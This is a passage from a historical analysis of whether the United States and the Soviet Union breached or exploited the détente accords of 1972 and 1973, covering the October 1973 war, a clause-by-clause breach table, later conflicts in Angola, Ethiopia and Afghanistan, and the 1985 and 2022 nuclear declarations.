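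On 30 October, Nixon invited Dobrynin to Camp David and spent more than two and a half hours with him. According to *Record of a Conversation with US President R. Nixon* (Dobrynin, 1973), Dobrynin began by reading out a message in which Brezhnev spoke of a "crisis of confidence". Nixon defended the alert without much energy. He promised that he would not let Israel force the Third Army to surrender, and said Israel would eventually have to return to the lines of 22 October. He explained that he had not yet used his full influence on Israel because he would need it later to get a peace settlement.

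After Fahmy told him that Cairo saw practically all of Brezhnev's messages to Nixon on the Middle East, Kissinger concluded that Brezhnev had written the letter of 24 October so harshly mainly for Sadat's benefit. He told the Soviet ambassador that he blamed himself for not realizing this at once. His explanation may be right, but it was also a convenient one to give the ambassador.

Nixon also brought up the San Clemente conversation again. He said Brezhnev had been right to warn him that war could break out at any moment, and that he himself had long underestimated the danger. As Dobrynin was leaving, he and Nixon were alone for a minute in the courtyard. Nixon told him that he would never allow a real confrontation with the Soviet Union while he was in office, and that perhaps the Americans had "got a little carried away".

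## Did the Soviet Union break or exploit the accords in 1973?

Nixon made that admission in private. The public argument over Soviet conduct began before the fighting had stopped. On 25 October Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State and the leading critic of détente in Congress, called Brezhnev's letter a "brutal and threatening warning". He added that "we are right at the brink again", according to JTA's *Kissinger U.S. Does Not Consider Itself in Confrontation with USSR*.

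Others shared Jackson's view. Kohler, Gouré and Harvey (1974) wrote a book on the subject, *The Soviet Union and the October 1973 Middle East war*. Foy Kohler had been the American ambassador in Moscow. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the Navy during the war, made a similar argument after he retired.

### The charge against Moscow

Critics point first to the three days before the attack, when Moscow knew that war was imminent and flew Soviet families out without telling Washington. They argue that a government that took its "special responsibility" to prevent conflicts seriously would have warned Washington.

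Soviet leaders then armed the attackers. They could have withheld supplies to force an early ceasefire, but they began their airlift while Egypt still held its gains. The critics could add that, just before the ceasefire of 22 October, the Egyptians fired two Scud missiles at Israeli troops in Sinai "with Soviet support", according to *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Quandt, 2023).

The Soviet appeals to other Arab governments are harder to excuse than the arms shipments. A patron may feel bound to replace a client's lost tanks, but a government trying to contain a war doesn't ask more countries to support it. Brezhnev undoubtedly sent at least one such appeal, to Algeria. The critics' last point is his letter of 24 October, which they read as a threat to send troops.

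They also thought that détente had made Washington soft. On 8 October Kissinger warned that "detente cannot survive irresponsibility in any area, including the Middle East", but four days later he called the Soviet airlift "moderate". The National Security Archive's *New Kissinger Telcons Shed Light on U.S. Policy during the War* notes that Jackson criticized him for it. The New Republic's *Russian Roulette* argues that Kissinger tried hard to play down the Soviet role, and that this may have emboldened the hawks in the Kremlin.

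### Breach and exploitation

These complaints mix two charges that need different evidence. A government breaches an accord when it does something the text forbids or fails to do something the text requires. It exploits an accord when it uses the accord's protection or language to gain an advantage, which it can do without breaching the text. Moscow might, for example, have taken a risk in Egypt because it expected Nixon to put the new relationship ahead of almost everything else.

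There is little evidence that the Soviet Union broke or exploited the accords in 1973. Becker (1973), in *The Superpowers in the Arab-Israeli Conflict, 1970-1973*, found that both superpowers behaved much as they had in earlier crises since the 1967 war. If so, the accords neither restrained nor emboldened Moscow in October. Kissinger and Haig thought at the time that the Soviets were taking advantage of Watergate, not the accords. Trust in Brezhnev had little to do with the American failure to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack.

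A more recent version of the charge starts in 1967. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, whose 2017 book is reviewed in the Washington Institute's *Book Review*, reject the usual view that détente restrained the Soviet Union in Egypt. They may be right, but if the Soviet Union was aggressive from 1967 onward, it didn't need the accords of 1972 and 1973 to act that way. Their argument is better evidence that the accords failed to restrain Moscow than that Moscow exploited them.

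The case that the Soviet Union exploited the accords' language is stronger than the case that it broke them. In his letter of 24 October, Brezhnev presented the joint dispatch of Soviet and American troops as "a good example of our agreed actions in the interest of peace". If Nixon had agreed, the Soviet Union would have made a large gain: its forces would have returned to Egypt with American approval, little more than a year after Sadat had expelled thousands of Soviet advisers. But Sadat had publicly asked both countries for troops, and Israel had advanced after the ceasefire, so the proposal was not simply a pretext.

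Dobrynin had a similar purpose when he advised Moscow to invoke Article IV, the consultation clause, over the American alert. He suggested doing so in the Security Council to "neutralize" the White House's propaganda. His proposal, the only recorded Soviet one to invoke the clause, was therefore at least partly a publicity measure, and Brezhnev did not adopt it.

American officials also worried about Soviet use of the agreement outside the Middle East. Fred Iklé, head of the US arms control agency, sent Kissinger a list of possible responses to Soviet activities concerning the agreement. According to the Office of the Historian, one was to tell Moscow that Washington "would greatly regret" any unilateral action that led to differences over the agreement's meaning. It is hard to tell from this how far Moscow had gone.

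Citing an accord is not suspicious by itself. Washington also did so when Nixon complained of "unilateral advantages" on 13 October and when Kissinger's committee accused Moscow in advance of violating Article II.

### The defense

The best-known defenders of Soviet conduct are Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat turned historian, and the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein. Israelyan's memoir supports them with an account from inside the Soviet foreign ministry. Their arguments vary in quality.

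They first point out that Brezhnev had warned Nixon in June. He did, and Nixon later admitted to Dobrynin that he should have listened. But Brezhnev gave no date, because he had none, and he attached the warning to peace terms he already wanted, so the Americans could easily take it for bargaining. The June warning also doesn't explain Moscow's silence in October. Soviet leaders could have repeated it in stronger words on 4 October without revealing anything Sadat had told them.

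But if Moscow had revealed Sadat's plans, Washington would almost certainly have told Israel, which might have struck first, and Moscow would have lost its position in the Arab world for good. It is hard to imagine Kissinger giving Dobrynin the date of an Israeli attack. The accords did not clearly require either side to disclose an ally's war plans, and neither government would have signed them if they had.

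The defenders also say Moscow had no veto over Sadat. He had gone to war against Soviet advice, and he refused a ceasefire in place on 12–13 October, although the Soviets claim they tried to persuade him to accept it. Quandt thinks this attempt came close to succeeding and is not sure why it failed. But Moscow may still have had influence over Sadat, because Egypt could not fight for long without Soviet ammunition, and Moscow increased the supply.

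Some defenders read the evacuation of the families as a deliberate signal. They argue that a government that wanted perfect secrecy would have left the families in place, and that Soviet leaders must have known American intelligence might notice the flights. But when Kissinger asked Dobrynin about the evacuation on the day the war began, Dobrynin didn't say it was a signal, even though that explanation would have helped Moscow most then. Moscow may have been willing to let the Americans notice, but it probably evacuated the families mainly to keep them safe.

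The Soviet defense is strongest on the letter of 24 October, in which Brezhnev proposed joint action before he mentioned acting alone. *'The Russians are coming, the Russians are coming'* (2013), an article in *Middle Eastern Studies*, concludes that there was no real Soviet threat and that Moscow wanted to preserve détente. Early on 27 October, Nixon sent *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, which quoted the sentence about acting alone to justify the alert. Brezhnev had written of Nixon finding it impossible "to act jointly with us", but Nixon's version replaced "jointly", the word that matters most to the Soviet defense, with "promptly". This was probably a slip, since Nixon also wrongly described the UN force in the same message as "including the permanent members", whom the Security Council had excluded.

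However, Article II covers threats as well as the use of force, and a bluff is still a threat. The evidence that nobody in the Politburo meant to send troops is good evidence that the world was in less danger than it seemed, but much weaker evidence that Brezhnev had kept his word.

Under one Soviet reading of "unilateral advantage", arming Egypt also did not violate the Basic Principles. Arbatov had written in February 1973 that this part of the Basic Principles contrasted with the American belief in "military superiority" and "positions of strength". On this reading, the phrase mainly concerns the balance of arms between the superpowers, not their competition for allies. But the words "directly or indirectly" make such a narrow reading hard to defend. Arbatov himself called the passage a renunciation, which is stronger than the text, and wrote that both sides should follow the spirit of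 the accords as well as the letter.

### Washington by the same standard

If seeking influence in the Middle East at the other side's expense was an offense, the United States committed it too. On the first evening of the war, Kissinger told the Chinese that he wanted to keep the Soviets from a dominant position there. On 23 October, according to a document collected by Burr, he told his staff that the war had put the United States in a "central position" and that the Soviets had been "defeated". A few days after the alert he said "we are in the catbird seat". The political scientist Steven Spiegel writes that one of Kissinger's objectives in the talks that followed was to win the Egyptians away from the Russians.

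Andropov told Brezhnev on 29 October that the adversary was counting on strengthening its position in the Middle East, among other things. If a Soviet document had discussed American losses the way Kissinger discussed Soviet ones, Senator Jackson would have cited it against détente.

In Kissinger's defense, Sadat wanted to move toward Washington and had gone to war partly to get its attention, and accepting a willing partner is not obviously taking advantage of anyone. But Moscow could make a similar case for helping its longtime partners, and neither argument fits well with a pledge to avoid gains at the other side's expense.

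Washington also did little to prevent the war. Hafiz Ismail, Sadat's national security adviser, met Kissinger secretly in February and May 1973. According to Quandt, who worked for Kissinger at the time, Egypt was moving toward meeting several of Israel's main concerns, especially on security, and was ready to make an agreement that did not depend on Syria, Jordan or the Palestinians. Nixon was already warning Kissinger of an explosion and talking of pressuring Meir. Quandt now concludes that a major diplomatic effort in mid-1973 could have avoided the war, although real progress would have had to wait for Israel's elections that October.

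Burr is less hopeful, because he thinks Sadat had made the basic decision to fight in October 1972. But most Egyptian accounts place the final decision after the June 1973 summit, which seemed to show that Washington planned no new effort in the Middle East. If they are right, the summit that produced the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War also helped persuade Sadat to start one of the more dangerous wars of the period.

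The most damaging evidence against Kissinger concerns the days after the ceasefire. According to a note to Brezhnev's hot line letter of 23 October, Nixon assured Moscow at 1:10 p.m. that day that the United States would insist that Israel respect the ceasefire. At three o'clock Kissinger met Dinitz, the Israeli ambassador. Quandt quotes Dinitz's cable, which reports that the Americans would not press Israel to return to the lines of 22 October and would give "all the cover support for our move". Kissinger wanted Israel to improve its position as much as possible, and said he would be fired if anyone knew how intimate he and the Israelis were.

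Quandt infers that Nixon did not know what Kissinger was saying and would not have approved. Kissinger says he may have unintentionally given the Israelis the wrong impression, and that they went much further than he expected. That is just about believable for his conversation with Meir on 22 October, but much harder to accept for 23 October, when he already knew that Israel had moved. Dinitz may have wanted to send his government good news, but his cable fits the American records of what Kissinger told him the next day about the UN resolution.

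Brezhnev's letter of 24 October was therefore a reply to a situation that Kissinger had helped to create. The critics tended to describe the letter as if nothing had prompted it, which is understandable because none of these records was public in 1974.

The other serious charge against Washington concerns the alert. In his memoirs, quoted in the published edition of Brezhnev's letter, Kissinger wrote that the United States had to reject the Soviet proposal "in a manner that shocked the Soviets". Nixon had signed a promise in June to consult Moscow immediately when a nuclear risk appeared, but Kissinger and his colleagues chose to order the alert first and explain it to Moscow in the morning.

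Kissinger seems to have accepted the criticism fairly soon. According to Dobrynin, he said late on 4 November that the White House had made a "significant mistake" by rushing into the alert, and that it would have been better for Nixon to contact Brezhnev again through the usual channels or the hot line and share his concerns frankly. He also called American fears of unilateral Soviet action "unfounded and exaggerated".

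This evidence calls for some caution. Kissinger was trying to repair relations, and he flattered his audience by saying that Brezhnev's nerves had been stronger than Nixon's. Dobrynin had good reason to report an apology to Moscow. But the account matches what Nixon had said in the courtyard at Camp David five days earlier, and what Kissinger conceded is very close to what Article IV requires.

Other nuclear worries during the war might have justified a call. Quandt remembers that around 8 or 9 October he saw an intelligence report that Israel had put its Jericho missiles on higher alert, although nobody has found the document. Later in the month, a Soviet ship that had set off a detector for nuclear weapons docked at Alexandria. Schlesinger doubted that it was carrying warheads for Egypt's Scuds. Article IV would not cover an Israeli nuclear strike on Egypt unless the strike threatened to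 draw in a superpower, but Soviet warheads in Alexandria would have been an obvious subject for consultation.

### What Nixon and Kissinger said in public

Neither man seems to have publicly accused Moscow, in October or November, of breaking either accord. At his press conference on 12 October, Kissinger said that the principal American objective was to end the fighting (*Press Conference by US Secretary of State Dr. Henry Kissinger*, 1973). On 25 October, during the alert, he said that the United States did not consider itself in a confrontation with the Soviet Union, though it "would resist any attempt to exploit the policy of detente". According to JTA, he also said that détente would have proved itself if the two countries could work together to bring peace to the Middle East. This postponed judgment of the accords until after a peace conference that had not yet met.

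Nixon went further at a news conference the next day, transcribed in The American Presidency Project's *The Situation in the Middle East*. He called the week the most difficult crisis since Cuba in 1962. "With detente, we avoided it," he said of a major conflict in the region. He credited his personal contact with Brezhnev, whose note he described as "very firm".

Nixon had an obvious reason to say this. He had dismissed the Watergate prosecutor six days earlier and made the comparison with Cuba while answering a question about whether he should resign or face impeachment. Spiegel thinks he was using the alert to justify staying in office. Time's *The Crisis* found "dismaying evidence" of how widely people suspected the president's actions. Nixon also told the reporters that he had ordered the alert himself "shortly after midnight", which was after Admiral Moorer had issued the order. According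 to Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig* (1973), Haig was worried enough about the remarks on Brezhnev to telephone the Soviet ambassador as soon as the news conference ended.

Kissinger's reasons were more diplomatic, since he wanted Brezhnev to back down without humiliation and needed Soviet cooperation for the peace talks the two countries had agreed to sponsor. He and Nixon also had to think of Congress, where Jackson was trying to make Soviet trade terms depend on emigration. Announcing that Moscow had broken the accords would have strengthened Jackson's case. Nixon told Dobrynin on 30 October that getting normal trade status for the Soviet Union would now take much longer than he had expected.

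An official with motives like these can still be right, and Burr also thinks that détente prevented a serious clash. The superpowers exchanged messages all week, and Brezhnev's mild reply on 25 October suggests that he valued the relationship. But on the night when the danger seemed greatest, the Americans made little use of the personal contact that Nixon was praising. Nixon's claim is also about détente as a whole, which included a private channel and years of meetings, so it is very weak evidence of whether either government had kept the specific promises in the two texts.

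### A finding for each clause

In the table, a breach is "clear" if no honest reader of the accords and the facts would excuse it, and "arguable" if an honest reader could decide either way.

| Clause | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, first: peaceful coexistence | No breach. The two countries never fought each other. | No breach, for the same reason. |
| 1972, second: avoid military confrontations | Arguable breach. Brezhnev raised the possibility of acting alone, but only after proposing joint action. | Arguable breach. The alert made a confrontation more likely, but Washington could call it a precaution. |
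| 1972, second: restraint | Arguable breach. Moscow armed the attackers and sought Arab support for them, but could say this lay outside its "mutual relations" with Washington. | Arguable breach. The American airlift was larger, but it came after the Soviet one had begun. |
| 1972, second: negotiate in "a spirit of reciprocity" | No breach. Hiding Sadat's pleas for a ceasefire was ordinary bargaining. | Clear breach. Kissinger helped Israel get around a ceasefire he had just negotiated with Brezhnev. |
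| 1972, second: unilateral advantage | Arguable breach. Joint intervention would have put Soviet troops back in Egypt, but Egypt had asked for them. | Arguable breach. Officials set out to reduce Soviet influence, but Sadat wanted to change sides. |
| 1972, third: prevent conflicts | Arguable breach. Moscow kept quiet for three days, but the text does not say that it must reveal an ally's plans. | Arguable breach. Washington put off diplomacy despite warnings, but the text does not say when the duty begins. |
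| 1972, fifth: exchange views | No breach. The text requires no particular information. | No breach, for the same reason. |
| 1972, eleventh: no special rights | No breach. Moscow worked through the Security Council. | No breach. Nixon told Dobrynin that other countries would be "fifth wheels" in the peace talks, but he claimed no right to exclude them. |
| 1973, Article I: prevent dangerous situations | Arguable breach. The letter of 24 October made a bad situation worse, but Israel's advance had caused it. | Arguable breach. The latitude given to Israel led to the crisis, but Israel made its own decisions. |
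| 1973, Article II: no threat or use of force | Arguable breach. The letter implied force against Israel, but in support of a UN ceasefire. | Arguable breach. The alert was meant to shock Moscow, but Washington could call it defensive. |
| 1973, Article IV: consult | No breach. Brezhnev wrote before acting and asked for an immediate reply. | Arguable breach. American nuclear forces were on alert for six hours before the reply arrived. |
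| 1973, Article V: inform others | No breach. Informing others is optional. | No breach. NATO allies complained that they had no advance notice of the alert, but they had no right to it. |

American conduct was close to a clear breach of Article IV. Washington put its nuclear forces on alert because of the Soviet Union, so it can hardly say that it saw no risk of nuclear conflict, yet it took until the next morning to answer a letter that it could have answered over the hot line. Its best defense is that the two governments had been exchanging messages all week, and that the article does not stop a party from readying its forces before it talks.

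"Reciprocity" is as vague as anything else in the Basic Principles, but a vague standard can still have clear cases. The lack of a similar case on the Soviet side may partly be due to the archives, since Quandt points out that the written record comes overwhelmingly from the American and Israeli side. Historians can read what Kissinger told Dinitz within hours of Nixon's promise to Brezhnev, but they have much less on what Soviet officials were telling Cairo and Damascus.

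## What did the pledges change after 1973?

Neither government renounced the accords after the October war. Nixon visited the Soviet Union from 27 June to 3 July 1974. The joint communiqué, which Bennett and Malik (1974) sent to the United Nations in *Letter Dated 8 August 1974*, listed both accords among four especially important documents from the earlier summits. The two sides promised to go on reshaping their relations "in strict conformity with the spirit and the letter" of what they had agreed. The passage on the Middle East discussed a future peace conference but not the alert, the airlifts or what restraint should have meant the previous October. The two governments therefore entered their next contest with the same vague text.

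### Angola, 1975–76

That contest came in Angola, where three movements fought for power as Portugal gave up its colony in November 1975. Moscow had long backed one of them, the MPLA, and in 1975 it sent the group weapons and helped carry thousands of Cuban soldiers to Angola. Kissinger said at a news conference on 14 January 1976 that the Soviet Union had sent close to $200 million of equipment in nine months, as much as all other countries together had sent to the rest of sub-Saharan Africa (Department of State Bulletin, 1976).

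The United States repeatedly invoked the Basic Principles over Angola. In late November 1975, according to the U.S. Department of State, Kissinger said in a speech that the United States would never let détente become "a subterfuge for unilateral advantage". According to a transcript at the National Security Archive (1975), he offered Dobrynin a deal by telephone on 10 December under which the United States would show restraint and try to get all foreign forces out if outside countries promised to send no more arms. In January 1976 he told reporters that the Soviet move ran counter to principles the two countries had "jointly enunciated", and a week later he took the complaint to Moscow.

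Brezhnev did not want to discuss Angola. "Angola is not my country," he told reporters before the talks began, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Secretary Kissinger's Trip to Moscow* (1976). After the reporters left, Kissinger said that a great power must show restraint and "not strive for unilateral advantage". Brezhnev asked whether he meant that some kind of war might break out. Kissinger said it was not a threat of war, which also made it hard for either of them to invoke the 1973 agreement's consultation clause. Brezhnev then denied any Soviet military presence in Angola, said Cuba had agreed to help after others had attacked, and asked to return to strategic arms. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting Transcript, Kissinger and Brezhnev Discuss Angola in Moscow* (1975) seems to be from the same visit, despite its date. In it, Brezhnev jokes that a map behind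 a curtain shows the Soviet attack on the United States. When Kissinger replies, "Of course. From Angola!", Brezhnev tells him not to mention that word.

Gromyko gave a fuller answer on 23 January, according to another record at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Kissinger told him that Soviet planes were making twenty flights a week from Cuba to Angola, carrying 200 troops a day. He called this inconsistent with the principles "we signed in June 1972" (they were signed in May). Gromyko replied that South Africa had invaded Angola, that Moscow was openly helping a legitimate government, and that it had never discouraged a coalition there. He said he could not speak for Cuba, and that the Cubans were a matter between Cuba and Angola. He accepted the standard against seeking unilateral gain but denied that it applied to Soviet actions, saying that the Soviet Union "seeks no unilateral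 gain in Angola".

By then, the phrase "unilateral advantage" had become something of a joke between Gromyko and Kissinger. Later that morning, Gromyko assured Kissinger that he had sought nothing on a recent trip to Japan that would hurt American interests, and asked if Kissinger was disappointed. "We recognize you gained no unilateral advantage in Japan," Kissinger said.

Kissinger had the stronger argument about the Cubans, since Soviet planes were flying them in. But South African troops had indeed invaded Angola, and the United States was also involved. Kissinger told Gromyko that American military aid had started only after massive Soviet support for the MPLA. He did not mention that Ford had approved a covert program in July 1975 to help the MPLA's rivals, months before most of the Cuban troops arrived. Both sides arguably breached the pledges, as in October 1973.

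Washington also struggled to say what the consequences of a breach would be. When Kissinger called Soviet actions incompatible with détente, a reporter asked him, "What is the 'or else'?" His answer, in a transcript at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, separated the parts of the relationship that two superpowers cannot avoid from those that Washington could adjust in response to Soviet behavior. Strategic arms fell in the first group. At the January news conference, Kissinger said that SALT was not a favor to Moscow and confirmed that the talks would not suffer even if the Soviets had not pulled back from Angola by the end of his trip, though he warned that a general decline in relations could harm them over time. This was far from the linkage of 1969. Congress had meanwhile refused to fund more covert aid. The MPLA won, and Cuban troops stayed in Angola until 1991.

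### The Horn of Africa and Afghanistan

In the Horn of Africa, the Soviet Union switched its support from Somalia to Ethiopia while the two were at war. Somalia had a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union and gave it naval facilities. In July 1977, Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia, just as Moscow was starting to arm Ethiopia's new revolutionary government. Somalia expelled its Soviet advisers in November. Moscow then began a large airlift and sealift to Ethiopia, and about 16,000 Cuban troops followed. By March 1978, the Somalis were withdrawing.

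Jackson's *The Ogaden War and the Demise of Détente* reports that President Jimmy Carter wrote to Brezhnev on 25 January 1978, asking him to recall Soviet and Cuban military personnel at once. Carter warned Boris Ponomarev, a senior Soviet party official, in person the same day, but Ponomarev did not seem to get the message, according to the National Security Archive's *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980*. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance repeated the demand to Dobrynin in February. On 1 March Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told Dobrynin that he feared for Western oil routes and for Saudi Arabia. His complaint was about American interests and did not depend on the Basic Principles. The consultation clause had little bearing either, since a war over the Ogaden carried no obvious nuclear risk.

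The Soviets defended their role in Ethiopia in much the same way as they had in Angola. In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, Dobrynin (1978) wrote that he dismissed Brzezinski's arguments about the Cubans by saying that Cuba was a sovereign country. He justified the Soviet presence by saying that Ethiopia had suffered aggression and had asked for help. That month, a Soviet analyst told a Western journalist that "we had no choice but to answer the call for help," according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

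Moscow had a stronger case in the Horn of Africa than in either of the other two conflicts. According to TIME's *Nation*, Brzezinski wanted a show of force, but Vance objected that Ethiopia had invited the Soviets and Cubans to help repel an invasion, which made it harder to accuse Moscow of aggression. Vance won that argument. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XVII, Part 1* documents another dispute between them, over whether to make progress on SALT depend on Soviet conduct in the Horn.

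Moscow had a much weaker case in Afghanistan. On 27 December 1979, Soviet troops stormed the palace of Hafizullah Amin, the communist leader who had been asking for Soviet help, killed him and installed a rival. Moscow said that the Afghan government had invited it in under a friendship treaty signed a year earlier, and cited the right of self-defense. Both arguments fit the exceptions in Article VI of the 1973 agreement, but the first was weak because Soviet troops had killed the head of the government that Moscow said had invited them. The Soviet Union was itself using force against another country, which Article II was supposed to prevent.

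Carter protested over the hot line. Brezhnev repeated that the Afghans had asked for help, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue. In a televised address on 4 January 1980, Carter accused Moscow of violating international law and the UN Charter, both older and firmer than the accords. He imposed penalties, including a partial embargo on grain sales, and asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II treaty. The vote never took place. Carter had held up strategic arms control over a Soviet intervention, which Kissinger had refused to do over Angola. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for nine years.

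### What Moscow complained about

Soviet leaders had grievances of their own, and some of them are hard to dismiss.

The Soviets had expected to share in Middle East diplomacy. In the 1974 communiqué, the two countries, as co-chairmen of the Geneva peace conference, said it should resume as soon as possible and agreed to stay in close touch to coordinate their efforts. Kissinger instead mediated between Israel and its neighbors himself. He had arranged three agreements by the time he visited Moscow in January 1976, where Gromyko was still asking how to reassemble the conference. Gromyko wanted the Palestinians there from the start, while Kissinger said they must first accept Israel's existence. Gromyko suggested that both sides make their concessions at the same time, but the two men did not agree. Carter later brought Egypt and Israel to a peace treaty without Moscow. The United States had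 gained a dominant position in the region by reducing Soviet influence, and a Soviet official could fairly ask why this counted as diplomacy when Soviet gains in Africa counted as a breach of the pledges.

Trade was the second grievance. In October 1972 the two governments signed a trade agreement that would have given Soviet goods the same tariff terms as most countries' goods, but it needed action by Congress. Brezhnev was already disappointed by the lack of progress in June 1973, according to the Nixon Foundation's *1973 Brezhnev visit* (2014). A year later, the two leaders again said they wanted the agreement in force as early as possible. The Jackson–Vanik amendment then tied the tariff terms to freedom of emigration, which mainly concerned Soviet Jews. Around the turn of 1975, Moscow rejected the compromise on emigration and abandoned the trade agreement. The Office of the Historian's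 *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012) has a whole chapter on the emigration dispute. The text of the Basic Principles supported Moscow's complaint, since the seventh principle commits both countries to "actively promote" trade and the first includes non-interference in internal affairs. Nixon and Ford could reply that they had opposed the amendment, but that would not have impressed Moscow, which had signed with the United States as a whole, not just its executive branch.

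The last grievance was about China. Gromyko told Kissinger in January 1976 that Beijing's policy was "totally counter" to the line the two superpowers had agreed, and that American leaders deliberately avoided saying so. Kissinger answered that Washington did not give the Chinese a veto over its policy, but he did not mention how much Washington told them. On 24 June 1973, two days after the second accord was signed, the White House prepared a message to the Chinese about what Brezhnev had just told Nixon. The text, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *China Exchanges* (1973), reports that Brezhnev would wait a little for China's answer to his proposed non-aggression treaty and then publish the draft. The proposal was not much of a secret, since the Chinese had told Washington about it first, but Brezhnev is unlikely to have thought the message friendly. In January 1979, Carter opened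 full diplomatic relations with Beijing.

### The effect at home

Kissinger told the Senate in September 1974 that the accords were a yardstick, and his opponents then used them as one against him. The pledges made the Cuban troops in Angola look like cheating rather than one more move in a long rivalry, and they made the administration look foolish for having trusted the Soviets.

Kissinger openly told Gromyko it was a tragedy that people who had supported détente "will increasingly be put into the position of attacking this policy". His own position was already weaker. According to the National Security Archive, he had lost his second post, as national security adviser, in a reshuffle in late 1975, and news of the covert aid in Angola had leaked to the press that December.

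Ronald Reagan was meanwhile challenging Ford for the Republican nomination and arguing that détente benefited only the Soviet Union. On 24 February 1976, the day of the New Hampshire primary, Brezhnev told a Communist Party congress that détente did not abolish the laws of the class struggle. This was standard Soviet doctrine, but the timing was bad for Ford. On 1 March Ford told a television interviewer in Florida that he no longer used the word "détente" and preferred to speak of "peace through strength". He still wanted a SALT agreement, so his policy had changed less than his wording.

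Many on the left also objected to détente, because it put dealings between great powers ahead of human rights, and the Hoover Institution counts Carter among them. Carter came to share the conservatives' complaint as well, telling graduating naval officers in June 1978 that détente seemed to mean to the Soviets "a continuing aggressive struggle for political advantage". Arbatov had told Soviet readers roughly the same thing five years earlier.

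Historians differ on when and why détente ended. The Strategy Bridge's *Détente Under Fire* (2020) argues that events in Ethiopia ended it before Soviet troops entered Kabul, and quotes Brzezinski's remark about its burial "in the sands of the Ogaden". The National Security Archive gives a version of the remark in which SALT was buried there, and finds this ironic because neither side thought the Horn of Africa very important. The Wilson Center's *The 1972 Moscow Summit* blames an "oversold" détente and the American idea that it was indivisible, which tied arms control to everything else.

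The accords were only partly to blame for the backlash. South Vietnam fell in April 1975, Soviet missile programs were growing, and Jackson was fighting détente before Angola was in the news. Americans would have disliked the Cuban expedition even without the accords. The pledges added the charge of bad faith, which is harder to answer than a charge of rivalry.

### Did the accords do any good?

The best case for them has three parts, of unequal strength.

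First, the two governments kept reaffirming the pledges. They did so in 1974, as described above, and the preamble to the SALT II treaty of June 1979 takes the Basic Principles as its starting point. Six months after that treaty, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and Soviet leaders seem to have seen no contradiction. Because the text permits two readings, either side could reaffirm it without giving anything up.

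The second change, which mattered a little more, was that the accords gave each government an agreed basis for complaint. Kissinger could object to Soviet conduct in Angola without threatening war, using language Brezhnev had signed. Gromyko felt he had to deny seeking a unilateral gain, whereas a Soviet minister in the 1950s might simply have praised the revolution. But it is hard to find evidence that such complaints kept any troops or weapons at home.

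The third argument is that the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war. ChinaFile argues that their joint commitment made both sides more restrained and so lowered the risk of nuclear war. They may have shown some restraint, but the accords do not explain the peace. The two countries had also avoided war from 1945 to 1972, through crises over Berlin and Cuba, before the accords existed. They avoided it again in the early 1980s, when relations were terrible and neither paid the texts much attention. Fear of nuclear weapons explains the peace in all three periods. Even if the danger did fall in the 1970s, the two accords were only one part of détente.

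Another occasion for consultation under Article IV arose in November 1983, when some Soviet commanders feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a nuclear attack. Historians dispute how close this came to disaster. Consultation might have helped to clear up the misunderstanding, but neither government is known to have used the article.

Kissinger, who negotiated the accords, and Garthoff, who watched the negotiations from inside the government, gave the two best-known verdicts. In his memoirs, Kissinger dismissed the 1973 agreement as having achieved little that was positive. Garthoff took the idea of a shared code of conduct more seriously and blamed both governments for how little came of it, since each applied the code to its rival and excused itself. Events in Angola and the Middle East support his view. According to Kent State University Press's description of a history of the Ogaden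 war, the problem began earlier, because Moscow wanted recognition as an equal while Washington wanted to draw Moscow into a system that gave the United States some control over it.

Kissinger's verdict is a little harsh on his own work, since he had kept the text free of the plain promise that Brezhnev wanted. But Washington could also have avoided making that promise by refusing to negotiate.

### The declarations of 1985 and 2022

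Two later declarations contain almost the same sentence, which allows a rough comparison. In Geneva on 21 November 1985, Reagan, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also said neither would seek military superiority. Like the Basic Principles, the statement was purely declaratory.

That meeting led to the INF Treaty, which the two leaders signed in December 1987. The treaty banned a class of land-based missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 weapons under it, according to The National Interest's *What Was Kissinger's Greatest Achievement?*. A treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991.

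The sentence probably did not cause any of this. Reagan had used it in his State of the Union address in January 1984, and relations had stayed as bad as before. The difference was Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and was willing to accept inspections that his predecessors had refused. The declaration may have helped him argue at home that Reagan was not planning a war. It was mainly valuable as an early sign of what both men already wanted, and they backed it up with two years of detailed bargaining.

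On 3 January 2022 China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They added that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another or at any other state. Fifty-two days later, Russia invaded Ukraine. Vladimir Putin warned other countries that interference would bring consequences they had never seen, and within the week he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. In February 2023 he suspended Russia's part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals.

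Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in those months, and NATO did not fight Russia directly, but the statement deserves no more credit for that than the 1973 agreement does for the peace of the 1970s. Putin did not disown the statement, either. In August 2022, in the sixth month of the war, he wrote to a conference on the nuclear nonproliferation treaty that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should ever start one.

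## Why did broad pledges bind less than narrow ones?

The broad pledges bound little mainly because the two governments could almost never agree that either had violated them. The lack of enforcement explains less. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two navies signed four days before the Basic Principles, also had no court or penalties, yet American and Soviet captains mostly followed it through the invasion of Afghanistan and the worst tensions of the early 1980s.

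### How a pledge can work without enforcement

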